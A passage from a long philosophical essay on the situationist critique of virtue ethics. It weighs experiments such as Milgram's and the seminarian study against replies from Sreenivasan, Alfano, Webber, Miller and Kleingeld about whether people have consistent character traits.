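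Doris replies that "cruelty in the service of pretense remains cruelty". He is right that pretending does not excuse the guards. But his argument also requires the influence on them to have been slight, and a student who thinks his employers want a brutal guard is under familiar and fairly strong pressure. In 2002 Doris argued that an unconvincing prison would strengthen his case because it exerts less pressure than a real one. He overlooked the possibility that the pressure came from the researchers and not from the prison.

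The evidence poses a problem for situationists. Finding a dime is a plainly trivial influence, but the evidence that it affects behaviour is weak. The effects of an insistent authority and of other people's example are well supported, but it is debatable whether those influences are trivial.

### Was another virtue at work?

Some philosophers, including Robert Solomon and Rachana Kamtekar, suggest that the participants may have had compassion but that another virtue outweighed it. Milgram's participants had agreed to help with a scientific study, and may have felt bound to keep their word or to obey a legitimate authority. The late seminarians had people waiting for them and owed it to those people to be punctual. A student who heard the woman fall while sitting beside a calm stranger may have trusted the stranger's judgement. On this reading, premise 2 is false or at least unproven, because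 a person with several virtues will sometimes act on one at the expense of another.

Harman (2003) replies in *No Character or Personality* that traits such as obedience and punctuality cannot explain why people behaved differently in different situations. As stated, this argument overlooks how a shared trait can contribute to such an explanation. If both the early and the late seminarians were punctual people, their punctuality cannot by itself explain the difference between the groups, but it can explain why being late had any effect on them. Similarly, sugar's solubility helps explain why it disappears in tea and not in an empty cup.

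Other versions of Milgram's experiment provide a better reply. When the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone, obedience fell to 21 per cent. By the same arithmetic as before, at least 44 per cent of people would obey him in person but not over the telephone, even though his authority and their promise to take part were the same in both cases. So if obedience is a virtue, most of the participants did not have it as a global trait either.

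Doris also doubts that the competing duty was strong enough. The seminarians were volunteers earning $2.50, and they had only just met the experimenter. Someone who puts punctuality for a short talk above a man who may be seriously ill cares about something respectable but is hardly a model of compassion. No one has suggested a competing virtue that would explain why people would pick up a stranger's papers only if they had found a coin.

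### Fear of embarrassment

The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver accept most of the results but dispute the explanation. Situationists in psychology often wrote as if situational forces, rather than beliefs and desires, caused behaviour. In a 2005 article, Sabini and Silver argue that the participants were confused about what was happening and afraid of embarrassing themselves, and that people underestimate how strong this fear is.

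Embarrassment could help to explain why people didn't act in Latané and Rodin's experiment. A student hears a crash and a cry, and sees that the stranger beside her has not looked up. If she gets up and nothing is wrong, she will look foolish, and even if something is wrong, getting up implies that the stranger misjudged it. To refuse, Milgram's participants would similarly have had to tell a scientist to his face that he was doing something monstrous. Embarrassment would also help to explain why so many more of them defied him when he gave his orders by telephone.

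Embarrassment explains some of the experiments better than others, and it does not explain the effect of finding a dime. In the seizure study, each student sat alone in a cubicle and heard the victim over an intercom. All of those who believed they were the only listener went for help, compared with 62 per cent of those who thought several others were listening. Nobody could see the students hesitate, and those who did nothing seemed agitated, whereas the passive students in the smoke and falling-woman experiments were relaxed. Latané and Darley thought the passive students in the cubicles had left the responsibility to others.

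If Sabini and Silver are right about the central cases, a silent stranger is more than a trivial influence, because he triggers a powerful motive that most people underestimate. This makes failures less puzzling and easier to predict, since people will tend to fail where doing the right thing means making a scene. It does less to show that most people are virtuous. A student who leaves a woman in pain to avoid looking foolish has acted from an understandable motive, but not a compassionate one. The account explains these failures through ordinary psychology, but it leaves step 3 more or less intact, because Sabini and Silver accept that morally unimportant features of a situation can influence what people do.

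### Why traits seem obvious

Harman also has an argument that depends less on any particular experiment. Most people think it obvious that their acquaintances have characters. But psychologists have found that observers tend to attribute an action to the agent's character and overlook the situation, a tendency they call the fundamental attribution error. If people would see character whether or not it was there, their impression of seeing it is poor evidence that it exists. Harman compares the belief in character to a psychotherapist's belief that her method works, which personal experience alone does not justify.

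Clarke, in *The fundamental attribution error and Harman's case against character traits*, doubts that the error is widespread outside the laboratory and thinks one can explain the experiments without it. The match between children's reputations and their combined scores for generosity in the 1920s also suggests that everyday judgements can be fairly accurate. People may be bad at judging a stranger from one act and still be reasonably good at judging someone they see every day. Even if Harman is right about the error, his argument removes only one reason for believing in character, so it supports the weaker claim he now prefers rather than step 3.

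### Many small influences

Doris now calls himself a "character skeptic" instead of a situationist, and in his 2022 book he relies less on individual experiments. D'Cruz reports that the new argument starts from Doris's "Lotta-Little Principle", which says that complex behaviour usually has many causes and that a single cause rarely has a large effect. A person's compassion is only one of the many influences on whether she helps, so it cannot make her help reliably. Doris therefore thinks debates about how to interpret particular experiments matter less than they used to.

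This protects Doris from the next failed replication, but it fits badly with his original case. In 1998 the dime study was disturbing because a single trivial influence seemed to change almost everyone's conduct. If single influences rarely have large effects, that result was probably a fluke or an exaggeration, and it is no longer good evidence that circumstances easily overwhelm character. Romero adds that if the effects of situations are also small to medium, it is hard to maintain that they are disconcertingly larger than people expect. He also points out that the true effects of both personality and situations are probably smaller than the published ones. Romero nevertheless finds Doris's updated position largely persuasive, and thinks Doris has dealt well with the worries about replication in the classic studies.

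The new argument retains some force. A hundred small influences can make a single act as hard to predict as one large influence. But they would tend to cancel out over many acts, as the research on aggregation found. For this reason D'Cruz thinks the principle does little harm to a trait like helpfulness towards strangers. People are morally free, to some extent, to choose when to help a stranger, so a woman with a high "batting average" need not worry that her mood affected which strangers she helped. He concedes that she should worry if she fails someone she was morally required to help.

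D'Cruz also objects that nearly all the evidence comes from single encounters between strangers. In one version of Milgram's experiment, the two participants had known each other for at least two years, and obedience was very low. Doris anticipated this objection in 2002 and agreed that few mothers would step over their own child because they were late. He attributed the difference to the situation, since close relationships involve affection and mutual expectations that make helping easier. But a long friendship consists partly of each friend's lasting disposition to care about the other. If Doris counts everything that makes people reliable as part of their situation, character will seem weak no matter how reliable they are.

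### From psychology to ethics

Even if most people lack the virtues, virtue ethics could still be right about how people should live, just as honesty could still be important if lying were widespread. The second stage of the argument therefore needs an extra premise. Harman and Doris at first supplied the claim that Aristotle's followers use virtues to explain and predict how people behave, as well as recommending them. Many virtue ethicists reply that they have always regarded virtue as rare.

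According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Doris seems to turn in his 2002 book from whether virtue ethics is true to whether it is useful in practice. If most people will never have the virtues, a theory that tells them to cultivate virtues may not help them much. This is a change of emphasis, because Doris had already granted in 1998 that a theory can describe people badly and still be right about what is good. He also argued in 1998 that virtue ethicists cannot dismiss the practical question, since Aristotle wrote that he was studying excellence in order to become good.

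In Doris's main example, a flirtatious colleague invites a married person to dinner while their spouse is away. Someone who trusts their own character will accept, confident that nothing will happen, whereas someone who has learned from Milgram will stay at home, knowing that sincerely valuing fidelity does not guarantee being faithful after drinking wine. Doris thinks confidence in character is dangerous because it leads people into situations they cannot handle. Harman similarly thinks society should spend less effort on building character and more on arranging institutions to keep people out of situations where they will act badly.

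D'Cruz thinks that giving up on character would do more practical harm than Doris admits. People make promises and trust one another because they assume people will behave consistently even when nothing in the situation forces them to. If D'Cruz lends a friend his credit card to buy beer, he expects the friend not to go on a spending spree, even if the friend knows that he never checks his statements. Doris replies that institutions, relationships and norms help people keep their promises, so nobody really depends on an isolated individual. That is true of most promises, but trust is most valuable where such support is missing, as with the unchecked credit card.

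The advice about the dinner is sensible, but it owes little to the more surprising experiments, since people already knew that wine and flirtation can endanger a marriage. Milgram's work is more useful, because people badly underestimate how hard it is to defy an authority in the same room, and someone who knows this can decide beforehand when she will refuse to go on. She cannot plan in the same way for influences as slight as finding a dime, because she cannot arrange to find one before each time a stranger might need her help.

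## Virtue ethicists' accounts of what a virtue is

Most virtue ethicists who reply to Harman and Doris accept that many participants in the experiments behaved badly. Their most common reply, which Michael DePaul and Christian Miller both give, is that virtue ethics never implied that most people are virtuous.

### If virtue is rare

Philosophers thought virtue was rare long before Milgram's experiments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Aristotle's remark in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that most people "avoid what is base because of the penalties, not because it is disgraceful". In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon describes a ring that makes its wearer invisible, and suggests that nobody who owned it would stay virtuous. Later in the book, a man who has led a decent life in a well-ordered city chooses a tyrant's life as his next one. Kupperman (2001), in *The Indispensability of Character*,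 interprets this to mean that the man had been good only from habit, in circumstances that seldom tempted him, and thinks Milgram's results support Plato's view.

Kupperman also reports a story that when Milgram's experiment was repeated at Princeton, the one student who walked out at the start was supposedly the man who exposed the My Lai massacre in Vietnam. If true, this is a striking case of consistency across very different situations, but it concerns one man, and people tell the story because it fits so well.

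Aristotle also described conditions between virtue and vice. A virtuous person does the right thing wholeheartedly. A continent person does it too, but has to overcome a desire to do otherwise, and an incontinent person gives in to that desire. Kristjánsson (2008), in *An Aristotelian Critique of Situationism*, points out that Aristotle placed most people between continence and incontinence. Milgram's trembling participants fit this description quite well, since many seemed to want to stop but didn't.

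Kristjánsson even finds the results encouraging, because he thinks the experiments tend to show that 20 to 30 per cent of people have robust virtues, more than an Aristotelian might have expected. But this counts anyone who passes one test as having the virtue. A person with compassion as a global trait would have to act well in all the experiments. Only 35 per cent of Milgram's participants stopped before the maximum shock, 10 per cent of the seminarians who were running late helped, and 7 per cent of students helped when sitting beside a passive stranger. If the groups were otherwise alike, at most about 7 per cent of people would have acted well in all three situations, and some of those might have done so for the wrong reasons.

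Doris anticipated the reply that virtue is rare. He doubts that thinking about a few extraordinary people makes anyone behave better, and he notes that virtue ethicists usually describe moral education as training rather than reflection on a rare ideal. His more serious objection is that a theory loses much of its appeal if its virtues cannot explain or predict how people behave.

If virtue is rare, it explains little of people's good behaviour. Suppose, for illustration, that two people in a hundred are truly honest and always return lost wallets, and that 58 of the other 98 also return them, from habit, fear or a wish to look good. Only two of the 60 returned wallets then come from honest people, so explaining a return by the finder's honesty will be wrong 97 per cent of the time. Alfano (2013), in *Identifying and Defending the Hard Core of Virtue Ethics*, concludes that virtues would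 become "loose cogs in our motivational machinery". Virtue ethicists have often claimed that the virtues explain more than this. Alasdair MacIntyre, for example, wrote that much human behaviour would be inexplicable without them.

Alfano sees a further problem for moral education. Someone who is not yet virtuous has to ask what a virtuous person would do, and do the same. She visits a sick friend because a virtuous person would, rather than because her friend is lonely. Virtue ethicists have long accused rival theories of separating people's reasons from their motives in this way. The objection is less damaging if the separation is temporary, as it is for a piano pupil who copies her teacher until she can hear what sounds right.

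Webber (2006), in *Virtue, Character and Situation*, thinks the reply that virtue is rare does not address Doris's claim. As Webber reads him, Doris denies that people have broad traits of any kind, whether good, bad or neutral, so a defender of character still has to say what the majority have instead of virtue. On Kristjánsson's reading of Aristotle, people who have acquired neither virtue nor vice are still swayed by their feelings and do not yet have a firm character. This answer fits the experiments, but anyone who gives it concedes most of what Doris says about ordinary people.

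### Acting for the right reasons

Harman describes a character trait as a lasting disposition to act in a distinctive way, and many virtue ethicists object that this leaves out most of what a virtue is. Kamtekar (2004), in *Situationism and Virtue Ethics on the Content of Our Character*, treats character as a whole set of motivations, including desires, beliefs, goals and values. In a virtuous person these support one another. Aristotle held that this requires practical wisdom, the ability to judge well what a situation calls for. A generous woman has to judge whom to help, how much to give and when to refuse, and Aristotle considered it a vice to give money away at every opportunity.

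Kristjánsson uses an imagined case to illustrate how little outward behaviour can reveal. A distressed young girl at a bus stop asks for 80p to get home, and five of ten passengers give her money. The table shows six of the ten passengers.

| What the passenger does | Why | Kristjánsson's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gives 80p | Wants an audience, and waits until more people arrive | Vain |
| Gives £50 that he can hardly spare | Feels overwhelmed by her sadness | Wasteful |
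| Gives 80p | Feels no compassion, but acts on principle | Continent |
| Gives some coins | Feels compassion and is glad to help | Generous |
| Refuses | Feels compassion, but fears people will think he is accosting her | Soft |
| Refuses | Wants to spend his only pound on a slot machine | Incontinent |

A psychologist who recorded only the gifts would count all five givers as generous, but Kristjánsson counts only two. The second, who is not in the table, is a very poor man who gives away the pound he needs to buy bread for his family. Alfano, however, uses donating one's last penny as an example of foolishness rather than generosity. Philosophers can disagree even about an invented case in which they know everyone's motives, so psychologists will find it much harder to score a real one.

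According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Kamtekar thinks that a virtuous person is consistent relative to her own values and plans, so her conduct may look erratic to an observer who does not know them. Swanson, in *John Doris' Excellence Adventure*, goes further, saying that even the best practical reasoning leads to decisions that the notion of cross-situational consistency cannot capture.

Harman allows that people differ in their goals and in how they see their situations, and that these differences affect what they do. Kupperman replies that goals and ways of seeing are a large part of moral character, so Harman has conceded what he had denied. For example, a woman who cares most about money and status will see a chance to cheat without being traced differently from a woman who cares most about inner harmony.

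Montmarquet (2003), in *Moral Character and Social Science Research*, adds that people's characters influence which situations they get into. Honest people tend to avoid situations that require lies. Generous people mostly show their generosity in long, planned projects, and a philanthropist absorbed in one might be no quicker than anyone else to pick up a stranger's papers. This is a fair reason to discount the dropped-papers experiment but a poor one to discount Milgram's results, because nobody should need a planned project to stop hurting a man who is screaming.

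In a 2010 work, Maria Merritt, Doris and Harman stressed how insubstantial the influences in the experiments were. The reasons-based account still faces this problem, because someone whose helpfulness depends on finding a dime is not responding well to reasons. Its defenders must show either that the results are unreliable, as the dime result may be, or that the participants had better reasons than the experimenters noticed.

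Julia Annas prefers to ask people why they acted, arguing that she does not discover her own generosity by calculating probabilities. Alfano answers that people's accounts of their reasons are untrustworthy, and cites research by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt in which participants read about a brother and sister who had sex once, used a condom, kept it secret and never regretted it. Most participants condemned the siblings and mentioned inbreeding or emotional harm, although the story ruled these out. When experimenters pointed this out, participants usually kept their judgement and said they just knew it was wrong. Alfano thinks we can easily infer that people also make up reasons for their actions. That inference is uncertain, because people who have acted on a settled value for years may understand their motives better than people reacting to a bizarre story.

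Badhwar's *Reasoning about Wrong Reasons, No Reasons, and Reasons of Virtue* discusses the related charge that situations often trigger automatic processes which bypass a person's intentional control. She points out that almost every ethical theory requires people to act for the right reasons and to be in rational control of what they do. If the charge is correct, it counts against Kantian ethics as much as Aristotelian ethics. It is therefore a poor reason to prefer a rival to virtue ethics, though her point does not show that people are in control.

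### When a test of honesty is fair

Sreenivasan (2002), in *Errors about errors*, accepts the experimental data for the sake of argument, but denies that the experiments tested character traits properly understood. As Montmarquet sets out the argument, a situation is a fair test of someone's consistency only if it meets three conditions:

- The person sees the situation as one that calls for the trait.
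- The behaviour is central to the trait, and not on its margins.
- The person has no overriding moral reason to act otherwise.

A boy who pockets a stray coin in a classroom but would never lie to a friend will score as dishonest on one test and honest on the other, so an experimenter will count him as inconsistent. But the boy may think that finders are keepers, and so not see taking the coin as a question of honesty. Even if he had doubts, keeping found objects is much less central to honesty than deceiving a friend. Or he may have taken the coin to buy food for a hungry brother. In each case, Sreenivasan would say that the coin test is weak evidence about whether the boy is consistently honest.

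How children see the coin could greatly affect the results. Imagine that 50 of 100 children take it, and that 15 of those 50 also lie to a friend, compared with five of the 50 who leave it. The correlation between taking and lying is .25, close to Hartshorne and May's average. Now suppose that 30 of the children who take the coin believe in finders keepers, and that none of those 30 lies to a friend. The other 70 children all think that taking the coin is stealing, and among them the correlation is .65.

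Nobody knows how often children misunderstood the tests of the 1920s in this way. Kristjánsson cites the child psychologist William Damon, who suspected that some pupils saw the tests as being about loyalty or helping their friends. Hartshorne and May found no significant correlation between children's conduct and their knowledge of the Ten Commandments or the Boy Scout code, but a boy may know that stealing is wrong and still think that keeping a stray coin is not stealing.

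Sreenivasan's first condition is scientific only if researchers find out separately how people see the situation, rather than inferring it from their behaviour. Otherwise, a defender of virtue can excuse any unfavourable result. Suppose a researcher reasons that a boy who is honest with his friends cannot have seen taking the coin as stealing. She will then set aside all 35 children who took the coin but did not lie, including five who knew it was theft, and the correlation will rise to .82. If she also excuses the five who lied but left the coin, the correlation will be a perfect 1, as it would have been after almost any pattern of behaviour. Researchers could have asked the children beforehand, among many other questions, whether keeping a coin one finds is stealing.

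Montmarquet objects to the first condition for a different reason. Seeing what a situation calls for is part of having a virtue. If a seminarian sees a man slumped in a doorway and does not realise that the man needs help, that is itself a failure of compassion. The condition should therefore excuse only mistakes that a virtuous person could make. A child can innocently believe in finders keepers, but a banker who thinks he may help himself to his customers' savings is not excused. This restriction is sensible, but it requires researchers to make a moral judgement before they can score the test.

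The second condition also needs care. Sabini and Silver dismiss the dropped papers as unimportant, and Alfano responds with evidence from ultimatum games, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. On average, players behaved much the same whether the sum was $10 or $100. Alfano takes this as a sign that how people act when little is at stake predicts how they act when more is at stake. But similar averages do not show this, because the players who were generous with $10 might have been mean with $100 while others did the reverse.

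In a 2008 paper, Sreenivasan added that a virtue shows itself across different kinds of situations that call for it, as courage does across different kinds of danger. Alfano responds by imagining two men, Romo and Schlomo. Romo would save a stranger from a train, a bull or a murderer, but only when he is in a good mood. Schlomo would do so only when he is in a neutral or bad mood. If a test varies the danger but keeps the mood constant, each man can pass it and count as courageous, although their patterns are opposites. Alfano concludes that a fair test must also vary irrelevant features, such as mood. The stranger needs saving in all nine combinations of the three dangers and three moods, but Romo acts in only three and Schlomo in six.

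The case against virtue does not depend on the honesty tests, even if Sreenivasan is right about them. Webber (2006), in *Character, consistency, and classification*, points out that Doris does not rely on the experiment Sreenivasan concentrates on, and that neither man defines "cross-situational consistency". Milgram's experiment meets the first two conditions fairly well. The participants' distress suggests that most of them saw a man in need of mercy, and refusing to torture an innocent man is central to compassion. Only the third condition, which would excuse someone who felt morally bound to obey, leaves much room for argument.

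### Rules with a moral trigger

Daniel Russell and Nancy Snow base their defence of virtue on Mischel and Shoda's theory of behavioural signatures, and draw on its distinction between the outward features of a situation and what it means to the person in it. For example, a woman might always speak up when she thinks her silence would deceive someone, and follow this rule at a shop counter, in her marriage and on her tax form. An observer who sorts her acts by place may still find her inconsistent. But her rule is stable, applies widely and refers to a moral reason, which is roughly what virtue ethicists mean by honesty.

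Whether the rule is a virtue depends on what triggers it. Suppose one cashier corrects mistakes in her own favour if somebody would otherwise lose money, and another corrects them if somebody might find out. They will behave alike while their employer checks the till, but would behave differently if they had Glaucon's ring, which makes its wearer invisible. A private coin toss can reveal the same difference on a small scale, because nobody else sees the result.

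Since the theory allows either kind of trigger, it shows only that virtue is psychologically possible. This may be enough for Russell. According to Alfano, Russell treats full virtue as an ideal by which people can measure their progress, and does not claim that any particular person has all the virtues.

### Inclinations that compete

Webber's own account starts from the observation that people often feel inclined to do things they do not do. He defines a trait as a long-term disposition to feel an inclination of a certain strength towards a certain kind of behaviour whenever a situation has a certain kind of feature. A person acts on whichever inclination is strongest at the time. Suppose one of Milgram's participants has an inclination of strength 6 to spare the other man. His inclination to defer to the experimenter has a strength of 8 when they are in the same room and 4 over the telephone.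 He will obey in the room and refuse over the telephone, although his compassion is the same both times.

Strengths assigned to inclinations after the fact can fit any behaviour, so the account needs an independent way to measure them. Montmarquet suggests measuring how much pressure it takes to make someone act badly. Milgram's participants needed different amounts of urging, and seminarians may differ in how late they have to be before they walk past a man in distress. Webber would like to observe a few people for years, estimate the strength of their inclinations, and predict what they will do when familiar features occur in a new combination. He accepts that this would be impractical and unethical.

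He relies instead on experiments by Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett, who also put the limit for trait correlations at .40. They compared white male students at the University of Michigan who had grown up mainly in the American South with students from the North. In a corridor, a man bumped into some of the students and insulted them. The experimenters tested the students' saliva for the hormones cortisol, which is associated with stress, and testosterone, which is associated with aggression. In another version, a very large man walked towards the student, and the experimenters recorded how close the student came before giving way.

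| | Southerners, insulted | Southerners, not insulted | Northerners, insulted | Northerners, not insulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in cortisol | 79% | 42% | 33% | 39% |
| Rise in testosterone | 12% | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| Distance when giving way | 3 feet | 9 feet | 6 feet | 5.5 feet |

In a third version, students finished a story in which a man sees an acquaintance trying to kiss his fiancée. Among southerners, 75 per cent of those who had just been insulted wrote that the fiancé injured or threatened his rival, compared with 20 per cent of the others. The insult made no significant difference to northerners' stories. None of the students attacked anyone, so a psychologist who recorded only violent acts in the laboratory would have found no difference between the groups. Webber argues that southerners' inclination to respond violently to insults explains all of these results, as well as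 their region's higher rate of killings that begin as arguments.

The experiments support Webber's claim that people can have inclinations that do not show in their behaviour. They give weaker support to his claim about traits, because they compare groups rather than observe the same person on several occasions. To show that a man has the trait as Webber defines it, the experimenters would have had to insult him repeatedly, in different settings, and find a reaction of about the same strength each time.

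The trait in these experiments is also hardly a virtue. On Webber's account, a person is virtuous only if all her inclinations have the right strengths relative to one another, which helps explain why Aristotle thought that fully having one virtue required having them all. John McDowell holds that a murderer's boldness is not a virtue, because he lacks a proper aversion to killing. Philippa Foot would call such boldness a virtue in people whom it usually leads to act well, although it does not operate as one in the murder. Milgram's obedient participants may well have had some compassion, but by either standard it was too weak relative to their deference to count as a virtue. Webber can thus hold that broad traits exist and still agree with Doris that most people lack the traditional virtues.

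### What virtue ethics has to claim

Alfano asks which claims virtue ethicists could give up without abandoning their theory. He borrows the idea of a "hard core" from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, who used it for the claims that a research programme must defend at all costs, while its supporters adjust everything else. Alfano puts nine claims in the hard core of virtue ethics:

| Commitment | What it says |
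|---|---|
| Acquirability | Someone who is not virtuous can acquire some of the virtues |
| Lasting possession | Someone who has a virtue will normally keep it |
| Consistency | She will respond to the reasons it concerns in most contexts |
| Access | People can find out what the virtues are |
| Normativity | Having a virtue is better than lacking it, and more virtues are better than fewer |
| Real saints | A small but not negligible group of people are fully virtuous |
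| Explanatory power | If someone has a virtue, it will sometimes help to explain what she does |
| Predictive power | Some virtues allow nearly certain predictions, and others only weak ones |
| Egalitarianism | Almost anyone can reliably act as virtue requires, even without being virtuous |

He thinks the situationist evidence mainly threatens consistency, explanatory power, predictive power and egalitarianism. He leaves out the thesis that a person with one virtue is likely to have others, because he finds it implausible and because none of the main arguments for virtue ethics depends on it.

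The two levels of prediction come from a distinction between high-fidelity and low-fidelity virtues. High-fidelity virtues, such as honesty and fidelity, require near-perfect consistency, so a husband who resists 80 per cent of his chances to cheat on his wife is not faithful. Low-fidelity virtues, such as generosity and mercy, require only that a person act on them much more often than one would otherwise expect. A woman who gives on a fifth of the occasions when she could may well count as charitable.

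Alfano uses this distinction to answer another of Sreenivasan's arguments, that observing each person only once in an experiment cannot show that anyone lacks a virtue. Alfano compares a high-fidelity virtue to a double-headed coin. If one toss lands heads, that is weak evidence that the coin has two heads, but if it lands tails, the coin cannot have two heads.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that honest people pass 98 per cent of honesty tests and others pass half, and that an observer initially thinks a woman has a 50 per cent chance of being honest. If she passes one test, that probability rises to 66 per cent. If she fails, it falls to 4 per cent. For generosity, a success is stronger evidence than a failure. If generous people give on 20 per cent of occasions and others on 5 per cent, one gift raises the probability that she is generous from 50 to 80 per cent, while one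 refusal lowers it only to 46 per cent. Walking past a stranger's dropped papers is therefore weak evidence that someone lacks generosity. Giving a man what seem to be dangerous shocks is much stronger evidence against good character, because hardly anyone would say that a decent person may do it now and then.

The reply from rarity is consistent with all nine commitments, although Alfano argues that it gives up explanation, prediction and egalitarianism. As he words them, the claims about explanation and prediction are conditional on someone having a virtue, so they could be true even if only one person in a million had one. The reply is also compatible with egalitarianism, because under good laws Aristotle's many, who avoid wrongdoing because of the penalties, can still reliably do what virtue requires. But if the reply is right, the virtues explain very little of ordinary conduct.

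Kamtekar's conception also fits the list, but her kind of consistency is hard for an outsider to observe and therefore hard to use for prediction. Sreenivasan's conditions preserve consistency by narrowing the range of situations in which it counts. The claim that a trait is consistent then has content only if researchers settle that range in advance. Russell and Snow make acquirability and consistency more plausible because their theory describes a mental structure that could produce a virtue. Webber's account contributes most to explanation and prediction, but the traits it uses to explain behaviour can be bad or indifferent.

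Alzola (2012), in *The Possibility of Virtue*, requires less of virtue than Alfano does. He says a theory of virtue is psychologically realistic only if virtues exist, people differ in having them, people can develop them, and virtues make appropriate attitudes and behaviour more likely. Even a correlation of .30 would meet the last requirement, but it falls far short of the near-certainty that Alfano expects of honesty. The second requirement is odd, since virtue ethics would hardly be undermined if everybody became honest.

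Virtue ethicists could probably give up the claim that virtue explains much of what ordinary people do. It would be much harder for them to give up the claims that people can acquire virtue and that virtue is consistent, because advice to become honest is useless if nobody can follow it, and honesty that vanishes in a bad mood is not what they recommend. Experiments on ordinary people provide only indirect evidence about whether virtue can be acquired. Better evidence would come from people who have worked at being good for years. Alfano cites a study in which Jeremy Frimer and colleagues interviewed 25 winners of a national award for volunteering and 25 otherwise similar people. The award winners were more committed both to their own interests and to their communities', and had integrated the two more closely, which is the kind of harmony between motives that Kamtekar describes. But the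 study did not test how these people behaved under pressure, and Alfano doubts that any ethics committee would approve the systematic tempting and tormenting that a proper test of a saint would require.

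## Local, mixed and bad traits as alternatives to virtue

If few people are virtuous, as many virtue ethicists accept, the rest must have some other kind of character. Doris thinks their character consists of many local traits. Miller thinks most people have global traits that are neither good enough to be virtues nor bad enough to be vices. Tom Bates and Pauline Kleingeld argue in *Virtue, Vice, and Situationism* (2018) that ordinary vices such as laziness, cowardice and selfishness could explain much of the evidence. Alfano argues that calling people honest can make them act honestly, and is less concerned with what they are already like.

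Suppose Priya always files accurate expenses claims at work but has hidden her debts from her husband for years. She is now selling her car, which has a failing gearbox, to a stranger. The buyer has not asked about the gearbox and would not discover the fault for months. All four accounts can accommodate what Priya has done so far, but they differ in their predictions about whether she will tell the buyer.

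### Honest at work, dishonest at home

On Doris's account, Priya has a local disposition to honesty and another to dishonesty. Doris calls a personality made up of such mismatched parts "fragmented", and thinks most people have one. He cites the extreme case of the Nazi doctor Wirths, who secretly treated Jewish patients after this became illegal and later committed war crimes at Auschwitz.

Neither of Priya's local traits covers selling a car. Doris thinks the safest prediction about someone in a particular situation is usually that she will do what most people would do. If 70 per cent of sellers would keep quiet about the gearbox, there is about a 70 per cent chance that Priya will too. Researchers could test this by checking whether people with accurate expenses claims are more honest than others when they sell a car. Hartshorne and May's average correlation of .23 suggests they would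 be slightly more honest, so Priya's record at work should make a small difference to the prediction.

Doris adds that a reasonably complete inventory of someone's local traits would reveal quite a lot about how she will behave. But such an inventory could be very long, because Doris keeps dividing traits until they support confident predictions. According to Alfano, Doris would replace courage with separate traits for storms, heights, wild animals and battlefields, and seems willing to distinguish courage under rifle fire from courage under artillery fire.

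A trait can be defined so narrowly that it only redescribes past conduct. Suppose Priya has filed 100 expense claims and four were false, all for taxis on Friday evenings in December. If claiming expenses counts as one situation, she is honest 96 per cent of the time. If Friday evening taxis in December count as a separate situation, she is always dishonest in that situation and always honest otherwise. A researcher could make almost any record look consistent by adding details until every lapse has its own category. To test whether the category predicts Priya's behaviour, the researcher has to define it now and check what she claims next December. The summer-camp researchers defined their situations in advance and still found moderately stable profiles, so some fairly narrow dispositions seem to be real.

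Narrow categories also require a lot of evidence. Ten yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone is watching or whether Priya is tired, produce 1,024 kinds of situation. If she has five opportunities to be dishonest every day, and all the kinds are equally common, it would take nearly three years to observe her five times in each. Doris can reply that most people repeatedly face the same few situations. That makes local traits useful for predicting Priya's next expenses claim, but not how she will sell her first car.

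Kleingeld (2015), in *Consistent egoists and situation managers*, raises a different objection with the example of a politician who helps people in need when cameras are present and ignores them otherwise. A situationist could credit her with the local trait of beneficence-in-front-of-cameras, but this would describe the pattern without explaining it. The pattern makes sense if she is an egoist who wants to win elections. This explanation also supports new predictions, for example that she will be more helpful in front of a national news crew than one from an unimportant foreign station.

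### Traits that are partly good

Miller agrees with Doris that most people lack the traditional virtues and vices, but thinks they still have global traits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes these mixed traits as combinations of morally positive and negative dispositions. Priya might believe that lying is wrong and want to think of herself as honest, but also dread feeling ashamed in front of people she loves. She has all of these dispositions at work, at home and at the car sale, although she acts differently in each place.

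Miller thinks honesty comes in degrees but has a threshold. A person who falls below it is not honest at all, and is better described as something else, such as "mixed" or "dishonest". Personality psychologists seldom use such thresholds, and would give someone Miller calls mixed a middling score for honesty. In an essay for the John Templeton Foundation, Miller argues that people's conduct in experiments with dice, coins and self-marked tests regularly falls short of what we expect from an honest person.

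If Priya lies out of shame, we would expect her to tell the buyer about the gearbox, since a stranger's opinion hardly matters to her, but if she lies to avoid losing money, we would expect her to keep quiet. We can't choose between these predictions if we know only that she has a mixed trait. Having a mixed trait implies that she will sometimes be honest and sometimes not, which is true of nearly everybody and would be equally true if people had local traits or ordinary vices.

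Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Character and Moral Psychology*, a review of Miller's 2014 book by sceptics about character, presses this difficulty. In one of its examples, Sara is helpful when she is in a good mood and unhelpful when she is in a bad one. She then starts a new job, where she is helpful even in a bad mood because she wants her colleagues to like her. A defender of mixed traits can reconcile this apparent inconsistency with her character by adding her wish to be liked to the list of things that bring out her helpfulness. The reviewers struggle to see what would count as inconsistent behaviour on this theory. They also doubt that the same combination of moods, beliefs and desires will recur often enough to make anyone's behaviour consistent.

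Another of the reviewers' examples is Greg, who is honest at every other opportunity because each honest act exhausts him. They use him to show that a pattern can be perfectly regular and still fall far short of honesty, which Miller would accept. Anyone who knew Greg's pattern could also predict when he would be honest. The weakness of the mixed-trait theory is that it gives an observer no reason to look for alternation in Greg, mood in Sara or shame in Priya until the person has acted.

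The reviewers concede that a true theory of character may have to be complicated, and that local traits may be no simpler. This complexity would be acceptable if psychologists specified the complications before observing the behaviour. Miller's theory could make real predictions if they measured how prone Priya was to shame, guilt and greed, and then committed to a forecast about the car.

### Selfishness, cowardice and laziness

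Kleingeld thinks that situationists overlooked the possibility that Milgram's obedient participants had vices other than sadism. They rightly ruled out sadism, because participants who could choose the shocks themselves gave only light ones, and then concluded that the situation best explained the obedience. But one participant may have obeyed because he was too cowardly to face a rebuke, and another because he was happy to leave a hard moral decision to somebody else. Such people behave well when it is easy and badly when it is not, so their conduct can look inconsistent even though their vice stays the same.

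This account also fits some of the differences between experiments. Milgram's participants stopped almost at once when two experimenters gave contradictory orders, and it is harder to leave a decision to authorities who disagree. In a 1974 experiment by Russell Clark and Larry Word, nearly everyone helped a man who seemed to have been electrocuted when the emergency was clear and helping was safe. Fewer helped when the emergency was ambiguous or helping was dangerous, as one would expect if many people believe in helping but are cowardly or lazy.

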